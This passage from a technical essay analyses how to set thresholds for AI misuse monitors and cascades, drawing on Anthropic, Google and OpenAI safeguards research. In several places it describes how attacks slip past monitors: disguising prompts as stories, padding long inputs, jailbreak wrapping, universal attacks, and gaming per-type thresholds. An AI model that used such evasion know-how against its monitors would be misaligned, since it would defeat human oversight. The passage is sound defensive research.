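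A supporter of minimising expected cost would add that the ceiling implies a judgement about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. At the invented service's base rate, the threshold of 0.90 minimises expected cost only if a miss is between 50 and 267 times as bad as a false alarm. If harm became ten times rarer, the same ceiling would imply that a miss is between 500 and 2,670 times as bad, even though nobody's view of the harm had changed. This criticism is correct, and an operator who believes that a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms should find a ceiling of 0.1% too strict.

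But the operator can base a ceiling on facts that are easier to establish than the harm from a miss, such as how many hours reviewers have and how often the monitor interrupts innocent users. Someone who has ten conversations a day would face a false alarm about every 100 days at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, and every ten days at 1%. People can say whether they would put up with that, whereas estimates of the harm from a missed conversation can differ by orders of magnitude.

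Before choosing a ceiling, the operator can also check how much detection each one would allow. Tong and colleagues designed a variant of the ROC curve that shows this. Its horizontal axis shows the ceiling that the data can certify at each threshold, instead of the measured false-positive rate, and a band shows the plausible range of detection. At a threshold of 0.90, with 95% confidence in each limit, the data for the invented monitor certify a ceiling of 0.17%, and the monitor detects between 49% and 61% of harmful conversations. At 0.95, the certified ceiling is 0.105% and detection is between 39% and 51%. An operator who had 0.1% in mind might well accept 0.17% in order to detect more harmful conversations.

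A ceiling on the average rate can still be unfair to particular users. If 1% of harmless conversations are about computer security and all the false alarms occur in them, an overall rate of 0.1% means that one in ten of them raises an alarm. Gao found a possible example in tests of an agent that used several kinds of tools. One monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, though the Slack figure came from only two false alarms. A separate ceiling for each group that matters would address this, but each group would then need its own calibration set, with at least 2,995 harmless items to certify 0.1%.

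### No guarantee about misses

A monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies every ceiling on false alarms. Gao's probe that missed all 38 of its cases came close to being such a monitor. Its false-positive rate stayed within the 5% ceiling, so an operator who reported only that rate would have called the probe a success.

The operator also would not notice if detection failed later. Suppose attackers learned to keep every harmful conversation below the invented monitor's threshold of 0.90. Daily alarms would fall from about 1,055 to 1,000. The daily count typically varies by about 32 in either direction by chance, so a drop of 55 would not stand out.

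It helps to set a minimum detection rate as well, and to reject any monitor that falls short of it at the threshold set by the ceiling. Before looking at the results, Gao required 80% detection at ceilings of 5% and 10%, and no monitor met that requirement at both.

The minimum can't have the same statistical backing as the ceiling, because that would require more harmful examples, which are rare. The formulas work equally well for misses, and Schirmer and colleagues used them to cap the miss rate in their mathematics experiments. But when Tong and colleagues wanted to limit missed warnings of state-led mass killings, only 60 of the 6,365 records in their dataset preceded a killing. Half of those went into training the classifier, and the other 30 were too few to certify a miss rate below 7.4% at 90% confidence. Tong and colleagues suggested limiting the miss rate to 20% for an analyst willing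 to accept false warnings on up to 40% of the records that did not precede a killing.

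## The case for a minimum detection rate with a second check

With false alarms capped at 0.1%, the invented monitor misses 45 of the service's 100 harmful conversations every day. If any of them could help someone release a pathogen, the operator may prefer to set a minimum detection rate first, use the highest threshold that reaches it, and deal with the false alarms afterwards. For a minimum of 95%, the highest such threshold in the table is 0.30, which detects 96%.

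At 0.30 the monitor also raises about 150,000 false alarms a day. Reviewers would need 5,000 hours to read them at two minutes each, so the rule is unworkable if every alarm goes to a person. But the harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm sets off. If it blocks a reply, a user loses an answer. If it only sends the conversation to a slower and more accurate monitor, it uses some computing time and the user may never notice. Under the slope rule, the threshold should be lower when false alarms do less harm.

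A second monitor can withdraw the first monitor's false alarms, but it can't correct misses because it only receives conversations that the first monitor flagged. This is the best argument for setting the first monitor's threshold by detection rate.

### A cascade with one threshold

A cascade is two or more monitors in sequence. In the simplest kind, the first stage scores every conversation and passes on those at or above its threshold. The second stage checks only those conversations, and the operator acts only on the second stage's alarms.

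The operator sets the first threshold much as for a ceiling on false alarms, but counts up from the lowest-scoring harmful conversation. With 200 of them and a miss rate of at most 5%, the limit allows ten misses, so the threshold goes at the eleventh-lowest score. The invented monitor misses eight at 0.30. (By the binomial bound, eight misses in 200 certify a detection rate of only about 93% at 95% confidence.)

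Suppose the second stage keeps 80% of the harmful conversations it receives and 0.3% of the harmless ones. The first stage passes on 96 harmful and about 150,000 harmless conversations a day, so the cascade produces 77 true alarms and 450 false ones. Write d₁ and f₁ for the first stage's detection rate and false-positive rate, and d₂ and f₂ for the shares that the second stage keeps. Then the cascade as a whole has

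d = d₁ × d₂ = 0.96 × 0.80 = 76.8%,

f = f₁ × f₂ = 0.15 × 0.003 = 0.045%.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a review of AI tools for testing computer defences, points out that the ratios d/f also multiply. The first stage's ratio is 6.4 and the second's is 267. Their product, about 1,700, turns odds of harm of 1 to 9,999 into about 1 to 6.

No single threshold in the table comes close to this combination. At 0.95, the monitor catches 45 harmful conversations instead of 77 and raises slightly more false alarms. At 0.70, it catches 78 but raises 10,000 false alarms.

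Still, the second stage discards 19 of the 96 harmful conversations it receives. This should worry anyone who adopted the rule because a single miss could be grave. If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, the cascade's daily errors are as bad as about 232,000 false alarms, compared with 150,000 for a single threshold of 0.50. The single threshold is better whenever a miss is worse than about 3,750 false alarms.

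The remedy is to lower the second stage's threshold as well. If that kept 95% of the harmful conversations and 2% of the harmless ones, the cascade would produce 91 true alarms and 3,000 false ones, compared with 90 and 50,000 at a single threshold of 0.50. The minimum detection rate therefore has to apply to the whole cascade. If the minimum is 90% and the first stage detects 96%, the second stage must keep about 94% of the harmful conversations it receives.

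### How the second stage does on hard cases

The result depends on the second stage performing this well on the conversations that the first stage flags. The 150,000 harmless conversations it receives are the most suspicious-looking 15% of harmless traffic, and probably include many from malware researchers and toxicology students. Suppose the operator had instead measured the 0.3% on a random sample of all harmless conversations. If the second stage's false alarms all fall within the suspicious 15%, its false-positive rate there is 0.3% / 15%, or 2%. The cascade would then raise 3,000 false alarms a day rather than 450.

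*Agentic Security* models the problem with a number ρ, the share of the first stage's errors on which the second stage simply behaves like the first. On the remaining errors, the second stage judges independently. For harmless conversations that reach the invented second stage, this gives

f₂ = ρ + (1 − ρ) × 0.003.

If ρ is only 1%, f₂ rises to 1.3% and the cascade raises about 1,950 false alarms a day. If ρ is 100%, the second stage confirms every false alarm and adds nothing. The paper warns that two prompts to the same family of models tend to fail on the same inputs. It recommends a second stage that comes from a different provider, uses a different kind of evidence, or is a rule-based check.

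Real judges can perform much worse than the invented one. *SilentCall* (2026) tests a cascade on 10,007 commands that AI agents sent to a computer's command line, including malicious ones from hidden backdoors. The first-stage classifier caught every malicious command but had a false-positive rate of 16.35%, close to the invented monitor's 15%. A language-model judge cut that to 1.73%, so about one false alarm in nine remained. At that rate, the invented service would have about 16,000 false alarms a day. The judge also raised the average time per command from 4 to 520 milliseconds.

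Two other results in *SilentCall* show how a cascade can go wrong. The smallest judge dismissed two malicious commands that the classifier had caught, so detection was worse than with no judge. In the other case, sending the judge commands rated as warnings, as well as those rated critical, raised the share sent from 42.9% to 63.2%. This increased false alarms, and it could not improve detection because the classifier had already rated every malicious command critical.

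Shared errors can be much more common than 1%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) surveys cascades that grade language models' answers, with Jev, the probability model from the prompt-filter experiment, as the fast first stage. In one grading task, the second judge repeated 96% of Jev's confident wrong answers. Even with the best thresholds chosen in hindsight, cascades gained at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy over the best single judge. The survey also describes a cascade that cut costs by 70% to 80% and lost less than 2% of accuracy. Grading answers differs from detecting rare harm, but the results suggest that a cascade can save a lot of money without improving decisions.

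The example service's invented labelled set is too small to estimate the second stage's false alarm rate reliably. Only 1,500 of the set's harmless conversations reach that stage, so a rate of 0.3% means four or five false alarms. The operator should label a fresh sample of the live conversations that the first stage sends to the second.

The first-stage scores of the conversations that the second stage confirms as harmful are also worth checking. If nearly all are above 0.70, a first-stage threshold of 0.70 would catch about as many harmful conversations and send 10,000 harmless ones a day to the second stage instead of 150,000.

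### A cascade with two thresholds

A first stage can also have two thresholds. Conversations that score below the lower one pass without an alarm, those at or above the upper one raise an alarm immediately, and the second stage checks those in between. The lower threshold limits how much harm the cascade can detect and largely determines its running cost. The upper threshold determines how many false alarms skip the second check.

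Suppose the invented monitor's thresholds are 0.30 and 0.95. Every day, 45 harmful and 500 harmless conversations score at least 0.95 and raise an alarm at once. Another 51 harmful and about 149,500 harmless ones score between the two thresholds and go to the second stage. If its error rates are the same as before, it keeps 41 of the harmful conversations and 448 of the harmless ones.

| Arrangement | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
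|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 alone | 45 | 500 | 8.3% |
| 0.70 alone | 78 | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.50 alone | 90 | 50,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.30, then the second stage | 77 | 450 | 15% |
| 0.30 and 0.95, with the second stage in between | 86 | 950 | 8.3% |
| 0.30, then the looser second stage | 91 | 3,000 | 2.9% |

Adding the upper threshold catches nine more harmful conversations that the second stage would have wrongly dismissed, with about 55 false alarms for each one. Lowering it to 0.90 would catch only two more, with about 250 false alarms for each. An upper threshold makes most sense where the first stage is already reliable at high scores, or where waiting for the second stage would let the harm happen.

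Some developers set both thresholds at once by sending to the second check all traffic that scores within a fixed margin of a central threshold. A wider margin misses less but costs more. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) warns that the margin must suit the threshold. Around a threshold of 0.15, a margin of 0.05 covers scores from 0.10 to 0.20, while a margin of 0.15 covers everything from 0 to 0.30. On the invented service, about 85% of traffic scores below 0.30, so the wider margin would remove most of the saving.

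Kramár and colleagues also consider the symmetric margin too restrictive. They let the two thresholds move separately, using a procedure that starts with the language model judging everything:

1. Sort the validation conversations by probe score.
2. Work out how much the total error would change if the probe cleared the lowest-scoring conversations instead of sending them on. Do the same at the top of the list, with the probe raising alarms.
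3. Hand conversations back to the probe from whichever end adds less error for each language-model call saved. The error can even fall, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.
4. Stop when the cost is low enough. The scores reached at the two ends are the thresholds.

The full method uses a convex hull at each end, so one expensive conversation doesn't keep it from reaching cheaper ones behind it. It minimises a weighted error, so an operator who requires a minimum detection rate would need to add a limit on misses.

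### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe cascades that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In their first cascade, they chose the threshold for each stage by a different rule. They set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which testers try to get past the safeguards, and this sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage. They set the second stage to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, when it ran alone.

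On WildChat, the whole cascade stays within the second stage's 0.1% limit, because adding a first stage can only remove alarms. The cascade may detect fewer attacks than the first stage does alone, because the second stage can dismiss attacks that the first one caught.

The first-stage model cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage model and sent on 10% of traffic, so the cascade cost about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as running the second-stage model on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that cost. The final system replaces the first-stage model with a probe that costs almost nothing and sends on 5.5% of traffic, which cuts the cost by about another factor of eight. Its second stage combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with a fine-tuned text classifier's score, weighted 0.45.

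Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system for a month in a shadow deployment, where it ran on live traffic but couldn't act. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic's 2025 system had flagged 0.38%, but the cascade can't account for most of that drop, because the older design flagged only 0.073% when the team rebuilt it for comparison.

| System | Production traffic flagged | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries |
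|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Single classifier that reads both sides of a conversation | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| First cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The final system had the fewest high-risk vulnerabilities per query, but that rate is based on one discovery, which is too few to show that the system is more robust than the first cascade. The first cascade matched the single classifier on both measures at less than a fifth of the cost, which is good evidence that a cascade can save money without losing much detection.

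A flag rate is the share of all traffic that is flagged, including harmful queries, so it is not quite a false-positive rate. Anthropic's public summary describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. As with the invented service's alarm rate, treating every flag as false gives a cautious estimate of the false-positive rate. Comparing flag rates can mislead, though, because a system that catches more attacks also flags more traffic. This may partly explain why the final system's rate is higher than the first cascade's.

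### Google's cascade for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues built a two-threshold cascade from their selected probe and a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On test data, their weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. They report that the cascade had a lower error than Flash at about one-fiftieth of the cost, but they show the cascade's error only on charts.

Sending a random 8% of prompts to Flash would have reduced the error only to about 2.59%. To do better than Flash alone, the cascade has to send Flash the prompts that the probe gets wrong and keep those where the probe does better. The apparent improvement is uncertain because most of the error bars overlap, and the team warns against drawing strong conclusions from the order of the methods. They also used the test data to pick the best points on the curve. They consider this harmless because only one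 quantity varied, but it may make the result look slightly better than it is.

The paper puts the share of traffic that the best cascade sends on at 8% in its main chart and its account of the error bars, but at about 3% in an appendix on choosing thresholds. Both shares are too high for the cascade to cost one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. If prompts cost about the same on average, that would allow only 2%. The cost figure may refer to a cheaper point on the same curve. The cascade would be far cheaper than running Flash on everything at any of these shares, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

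### Detection rates in system cards

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent* system card (2025) describes a two-stage cascade against biological misuse. A fast classifier flags content related to biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether the flagged content is dangerous. OpenAI chose the classifier's threshold to meet a minimum detection rate of 95% for biology-related content. OpenAI states in the card that it prioritized recall over precision and that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

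| Stage | What it has to detect | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Biology-related content | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content in a set of difficult biology examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The two detection rates can't be multiplied to show that the cascade catches 80% of dangerous content, because they were measured on different kinds of data. The first rate is for all biology content, including homework, and was measured on data that resemble ordinary traffic. The second comes from a deliberately hard test set that includes attacks an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The true figure could be higher, because most dangerous requests may be easier to recognise than those in the hard set, or lower, if attackers disguise the topic so well that the first stage never passes the conversation on.

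OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card (2026) describes the same arrangement for cyber attacks, with a topic classifier followed by a reasoning monitor. Its account of the monitor gives no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell what minimum OpenAI set for this cascade or whether the cascade met it.

### Human reviewers as the last stage

Reviewing all 527 alarms that the invented cascade raises each day would take people about 18 hours. One alarm in seven is real, compared with one in 19 at a single threshold of 0.90. This difference matters because people who see many false alarms become less careful with the real ones, a problem called alarm fatigue. Axelsson guesses that most people stop trusting a device well before half of its alarms are false. If that is right, most people would distrust even the cascade, because six in seven of its alarms are false. For half of its alarms to be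 real, the second stage's false-positive rate on the conversations it receives would have to fall from 0.3% to about 0.05%.

Reviewers act as another stage, so the overall detection rate is the rate for the earlier stages multiplied by the share of real alarms that reviewers recognise. If they recognise 70%, the service catches 54 harmful conversations a day, one fewer than it would with perfect reviewers, a threshold of 0.90 and no second stage.

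Reviewer fatigue can even make a lower threshold catch less harm. Moving the single threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 raises true alarms from 55 to 70 a day and false alarms from 1,000 to 5,000. If reviewers recognise every true alarm in the shorter queue but fewer than 79% of the true alarms in the longer one, the lower threshold leaves more harm undetected.

The system cards explain when OpenAI's reviewers step in, but they don't give the reviewers' error rates. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its enforcement process, and staff reviewed and banned every active red-teamer. This shows that the process can find determined attackers, but it provides little evidence about alarm fatigue because the people in that test really were attacking the system.

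An operator can measure how well its reviewers perform by adding conversations with known answers to their queue. Adding fifty harmful ones a day would also raise the share of alarms that are real from 15% to 22%, which might help keep reviewers alert.

Reviewing accounts instead of single alarms can also shorten the queue. In the GPT-5.4 safeguards, OpenAI analyses an account more closely once its flagged content reaches certain thresholds, and people review some of these cases. On the invented service, a harmless user with 300 conversations a month has a 13% chance of at least one false alarm from the cascade, but only a 0.8% chance of two or more if false alarms are independent. They won't be independent for a security professional, whose ordinary work may look suspicious every day. OpenAI expects its monitors to flag valuable work of this kind and offers separate access to vetted users.

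### New attacks

The most serious objection to a minimum detection rate is that it applies only to the attacks in the labelled set. Kramár and colleagues' probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attack prompts. When the team had another model disguise such prompts as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that sophisticated users may well succeed more often than OpenAI's 84% figure suggests.

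Detection losses also compound across a cascade. If a new disguise cut the hypothetical first stage's detection rate from 96% to 60% and the second stage's from 80% to 60%, the cascade would catch 36 harmful conversations a day instead of 77. The first stage would still appear to meet its 95% minimum on the old labelled set.

Red-teamers have found such attacks. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks, which work across many questions, against early versions of the ChatGPT Agent safeguards, and OpenAI says it patched all seven. Expert testers working outside Anthropic's reward programme also found universal attacks on the first cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

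The minimum is still worth keeping, since a monitor that misses known attacks is unlikely to do better on new ones. But detection should be measured on attacks that are as unfamiliar as possible. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. Their best probe missed about 1.4% of attacks. Those red-teamers may still have used familiar methods, so the test is only a partial substitute for new attacks.

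A second check also helps less if it misses the same attacks as the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a text classifier were less correlated on attacks than those of two text classifiers, even though all were trained on the same kind of data. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's therefore let fewer attacks through than using either alone. But averaging only helps with conversations that reach the second stage, so an attack that scores below the first stage's threshold is missed however different the second stage's errors are.

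Finding those attacks requires a check that doesn't depend on the first stage. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes safeguards against cyber abuse that combine model refusals, real-time classifiers and offline detection. An offline search can cover conversations that the first stage let through, though it may find an attack only after the harm has happened.

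## Whether a threshold chosen on labelled data holds in deployment

New attacks are only one reason a monitor may do worse in deployment than on its labelled set. Every rule for choosing a threshold assumes that the labelled ROC curve also describes live traffic. A larger calibration set reduces sampling error but doesn't help with three other problems. Harm may become more or less common while the scores within each class stay the same. The scores within a class may change, so that the curve no longer applies. Some of the labels may also be wrong, which would make the curve inaccurate from the start.

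### A change in the base rate alone

Suppose the number of harmful conversations on the invented service falls from 100 a day to 10, but the kinds of harm don't change. The ROC curve stays the same, but precision at a threshold of 0.90 falls from 5.2% to 0.5%.

A change in the base rate would not move a threshold set by a ceiling on false alarms or a minimum detection rate, because neither rule uses the base rate. The operator who minimises expected cost is affected most. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best threshold moves from 0.70 to 0.90, and staying at 0.70 has more than twice the expected cost of moving.

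A changed base rate is also the easiest failure to repair, since the operator only has to put the new rate into the formula. It is harder to know that nothing else has changed. If only the base rate has changed, the number of confirmed harmful conversations should change by the same factor at every score. The invented monitor normally finds 45 harmful conversations a day at 0.95 or above and 10 between 0.90 and 0.95, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. If reviewers confirm twice as many as usual in the same ratio, the base rate has probably doubled. If the ratio has dropped to 2 to 1, harmful conversations are scoring lower than they did, and the monitor is probably missing more of them.

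### Different harmless traffic

The overall false-positive rate can change when the mix of conversations changes, even if the rate for each kind of conversation stays the same. For example, a monitor might have a false-positive rate of 0.1%, with all its false alarms coming from the 1% of harmless conversations that are about computer security. If a well-publicised breach doubles the share of such conversations, the overall rate also doubles, to 0.2%.

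Two collections of ordinary chatbot prompts can differ by more than that. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) set the thresholds of seven monitors so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 WildChat prompts. At those thresholds, the monitors flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection that Karne filtered in the same way. If the invented monitor's false-positive rate rose by the same factors, the service would have 2,000 to 3,600 false alarms a day instead of 1,000.

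The LMSYS prompts were 79% English, compared with 46% for WildChat, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers in place of personal details. Either difference might explain some of the extra alarms. Some of those alarms may also be correct, because Karne's filter removed only conversations already flagged as toxic.

A threshold chosen with a statistical guarantee can still fail when new cases differ from the labelled ones. In the experiment on planted instructions, Gao used 100 harmless cases to set thresholds that should have kept the false-alarm rate within 10%, with 95% confidence. On 75 harmless test cases from different user tasks, the monitors had false-alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0%. Gao calculated that 14 or more false alarms among 75 would happen less than 0.2% of the time if both sets came from the same source, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

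Changes in harmless traffic cause the most trouble for a threshold chosen to cap the false alarm rate, because they shift that rate directly. The operator will at least notice a higher false alarm rate, because the number of alarms rises with it.

A threshold can also be unreliable when the traffic hasn't changed. One of Karne's monitors, gpt-oss-safeguard, gives so many scores close to 1 that its 1% threshold was within a hundred-millionth of 1. Numerical noise then decided some verdicts, and 17% to 25% of requests changed verdict from one run to the next. Karne took the majority verdict of three runs, but a deployed monitor that runs only once would lack that protection.

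### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their Gemini probes using short prompts, then tested them on very long ones. They made the long harmless prompts by padding ordinary coding requests with whole software repositories, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They hid attacks in similar material.

| Probe | False positives, short ordinary prompts | False positives, long harmless prompts | Misses, short attacks | Misses, long attacks |
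|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| Probe that uses the highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention probe with long training data | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The first two probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long prompts, the first, an attention probe, misses almost every attack because it takes a weighted average over all tokens, so a short attack surrounded by ordinary code may barely change its score. The second flags almost every long prompt because it relies on the highest-scoring tokens, and a longer input is more likely to contain a high-scoring one.

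The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, as it does with the number of steps in a conversation, so length alone could produce a jump as large as the second probe's. If each token independently had a two-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, an input of 6,000 tokens would trigger at least one about 1% of the time, and an input of 900,000 tokens would do so about 83% of the time.

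The selected probe averages its scores over short stretches of text and uses the highest average, which limits both problems. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

The table has only one threshold for each probe, so we can't tell whether the first two would have worked on long inputs with a different threshold. They would have if length had just shifted all the scores up or down, but no threshold could separate harmful from harmless inputs if length had given them the same scores.

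### Harmful requests in unfamiliar forms

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, found scores that overlapped in this way. They tested Latent Guard on 15 open models. It compares a model's activations on a prompt with its average activations on harmful and harmless examples. On new prompts from the same sources as the training data, every activation monitor in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.998. On prompts with misleading wording, such as harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with a violent-sounding word, Latent Guard's median AUROC fell to 0.62.

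With so much overlap, moving the threshold mostly trades one kind of error for the other. The team tested Latent Guard at its published threshold on prompts with jailbreak-style wrapping. The share of harmful prompts it missed and the share of harmless prompts it flagged added up to between 78% and 96%, depending on the model, compared with 100% for flipping a coin.

Mishra and colleagues also compared monitors at a matched false-alarm rate. They set each threshold so that the monitor flagged exactly as many harmless test prompts as the underlying model refused, typically about 4.5%. The model itself refused 32% of the harmful prompts. Latent Guard caught 23% when it read activations at the end of the user's request and 44% when it read them just before the reply. The 44% figure overstates the monitor's usefulness, because the score just before the reply largely follows the model's own decision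 to refuse. A monitor that reads activations there will tend to miss the harmful requests that the model is willing to answer.

Matching makes the comparison fair, but it sets each threshold using test labels, which no operator has in advance. A threshold set beforehand on ordinary prompts could do worse. But the team chose prompts that would mislead a monitor, so the results describe hard cases, not average traffic. Each threshold is based on about 24 harmless prompts per model, so the individual figures are rough.

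When harmful requests start to score lower, an operator who relies on a minimum detection rate is affected most, because the monitor no longer meets that minimum and the operator can hardly tell from the number of alarms. An operator who set a limit on false alarms also misses more harm, but false alarms stay within the limit.

### Updates to the monitored model

A probe may also work less well after a model is updated, because it was trained on the activations of one version. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open models, then tested the unchanged probes after 12 kinds of update. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 0.8% to 3.3% of cases, depending on the type. Fine-tuning reduced it by that much in 43% to 54% of cases.

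AUROC again understated how much detection was lost at strict thresholds. Across all the updates, probes for harmful prompts lost a median of 0.024 in AUROC but 10 percentage points of detection at a 1% false-positive rate. The detection figure is imprecise because the test set had only about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate amounts to one or two false positives.

Duan retrained probes on the updated models and recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations. In a smaller test, realigning the activations without new labels fixed all 111 probes that needed repair.

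After an update, the operator should therefore run the labelled conversations through the new model, score them again and recalculate the threshold, because scores saved from the old model can't show the update's effect. A text classifier that reads only users' messages will give the same scores as before, but one that reads replies may not, because the updated model writes different replies. This check detects changes in the model but not in how people use it, because it reuses old conversations.

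### Wrong labels

A 0.1% ceiling on false alarms allows ten among 10,000 conversations labelled harmless. Suppose reviewers had labelled ten harmful conversations as harmless, and these scored higher than every truly harmless one. Alarms on these ten would be correct, but they would count as false and use up the whole allowance. The operator would then have to set the threshold above every truly harmless score, where the monitor detects less than 45% of harm.

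The damage is smaller if the ten have the same spread of scores as other harmful conversations. With m for the share of supposedly harmless items that are really harmful,

measured false-positive rate = (1 − m)f + md.

An error rate of 0.1% would be very low for most labelling work. At a threshold of 0.90, it still raises the measured false-positive rate to 0.155% when the true rate is 0.1%. The operator would then raise the threshold to 0.95, which would lower the detection rate by ten percentage points.

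Errors in the other direction, where harmless conversations are labelled harmful, can make a threshold seem to fall short of a minimum detection rate. A minimum of 95% allows ten misses among the 200 conversations labelled harmful. If ten of the 200 are really harmless, eight or nine of them will probably score below 0.30 and count as misses. Together with the seven or eight real misses, that makes about 16, so a threshold of 0.30 seems to fail. The operator would have to lower it to 0.10 and send another 250,000 harmless conversations a day to the second stage.

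That takes errors in 5% of the harmful labels, while errors in 0.1% of the harmless ones can use up the whole ceiling. Label errors therefore most affect thresholds chosen to meet the ceiling. Minimising expected cost is more robust to them, because the best threshold depends on the slope over a wide stretch of the curve. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, neither set of errors would move the best threshold in the table from 0.70.

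Labelling errors also occur in real studies. Mishra and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Latent Guard's 44% to 32% advantage over the model's own refusals therefore came partly from refusals that the rule had missed. Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors account for some of their classifiers' poor results.

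Rereading the conversations can correct wrong labels, and rereading the ten false alarms at 0.90 would take about 20 minutes. But an operator who rereads only false alarms and misses will correct only the labelling mistakes that make the monitor look worse than it is. A harmless conversation with a harmful label and a high score makes the monitor look better than it is, and this operator won't reread it because it counts as a correct alarm. The second readers should also get a random sample of the other conversations, without seeing the scores or the original labels.

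### Calibrating on more kinds of traffic

An operator with traffic from several sources can calculate a threshold for each and use the highest. Pooling the sources gives less protection, since a false alarm rate of 1% across two sources of equal size could be 0.2% on one and 1.8% on the other.

Monitors miss more harmful requests at the highest threshold. To flag only 1% of LMSYS prompts, Karne's monitors needed thresholds that flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. Karne also counted how many of 344 harmful requests each monitor missed at the two thresholds. These requests are a hard test because the monitored model would answer every one of them in at least one wording.

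| Monitor | Missed at the WildChat threshold (of 344) | Missed at the LMSYS threshold |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 162 | 270 |
| WildGuard | 177 | 258 |
| Qwen3Guard | 245 | 330 |
| Attention probe | 259 | 328 |
| Latent Guard | 261 | 283 |
| Linear probe | 270 | 326 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 321 | 330 |

The source of the calibration data also affects which monitor looks best. Qwen3Guard missed fewer requests than Latent Guard with thresholds calibrated on WildChat, but many more with thresholds calibrated on LMSYS.

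Calibrating on several sources protects only against the kinds of traffic those sources contain. Mishra and colleagues set thresholds on harmless prompts that contained alarming words. At those thresholds, probes flagged 59% to 84% of harmless prompts wrapped in jailbreak-style text, while the models refused about 4%. The team recommends calibrating on hard harmless prompts, and their result suggests that the set should include several kinds.

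An operator can instead give each type of input its own threshold, which is useful when false-positive rates differ widely between types. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's original system, reports a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. A higher threshold for advanced chemistry would flag fewer legitimate questions, but it would also reduce detection in a subject where misuse could be especially dangerous. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives on these questions at the same level of robustness, so improving the monitor may be better than adding a threshold.

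Using a separate threshold for each type of input lets attackers choose which threshold applies to them. For example, if long inputs have a higher threshold, an attacker can pad a request until it counts as long. Each type also needs its own calibration set.

### How recalibration can hide harm

A shadow deployment, like the one Anthropic ran, lets the operator calibrate the monitor on real traffic. In a week, the hypothetical monitor would raise about 7,000 false alarms, enough to measure its false-positive rate to within about 2.5% of its value if reviewers check which alarms are false. But the measurement covers only that week. The monitor also blocks nobody during the test, so attackers have no reason to look for ways around it until it goes live.

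A threshold calculated from recorded data and then held fixed can go out of date quickly. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) describes a system that recognises ships by their radio signals. A threshold chosen to give a 5% false alarm rate gave 20.9% when the researchers reused it at least ten days later. Recalculating it from about five hours of new traffic brought the rate to 5.3% on the traffic that followed. The researchers knew which ship had sent each signal, but the operator of an AI monitor doesn't know which new conversations are harmless.

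The invented service might go from 1,055 alarms a day to about 1,680 for two quite different reasons, so having the software reset the threshold whenever the alarm rate changes may be the wrong way to avoid that problem.

| At a threshold of 0.90 | Usual day | More harm | Harmless conversations score higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 100 | 1,235 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.16% |
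| Alarms | 1,055 | 1,678 | 1,680 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 5% | 40% | 3% |

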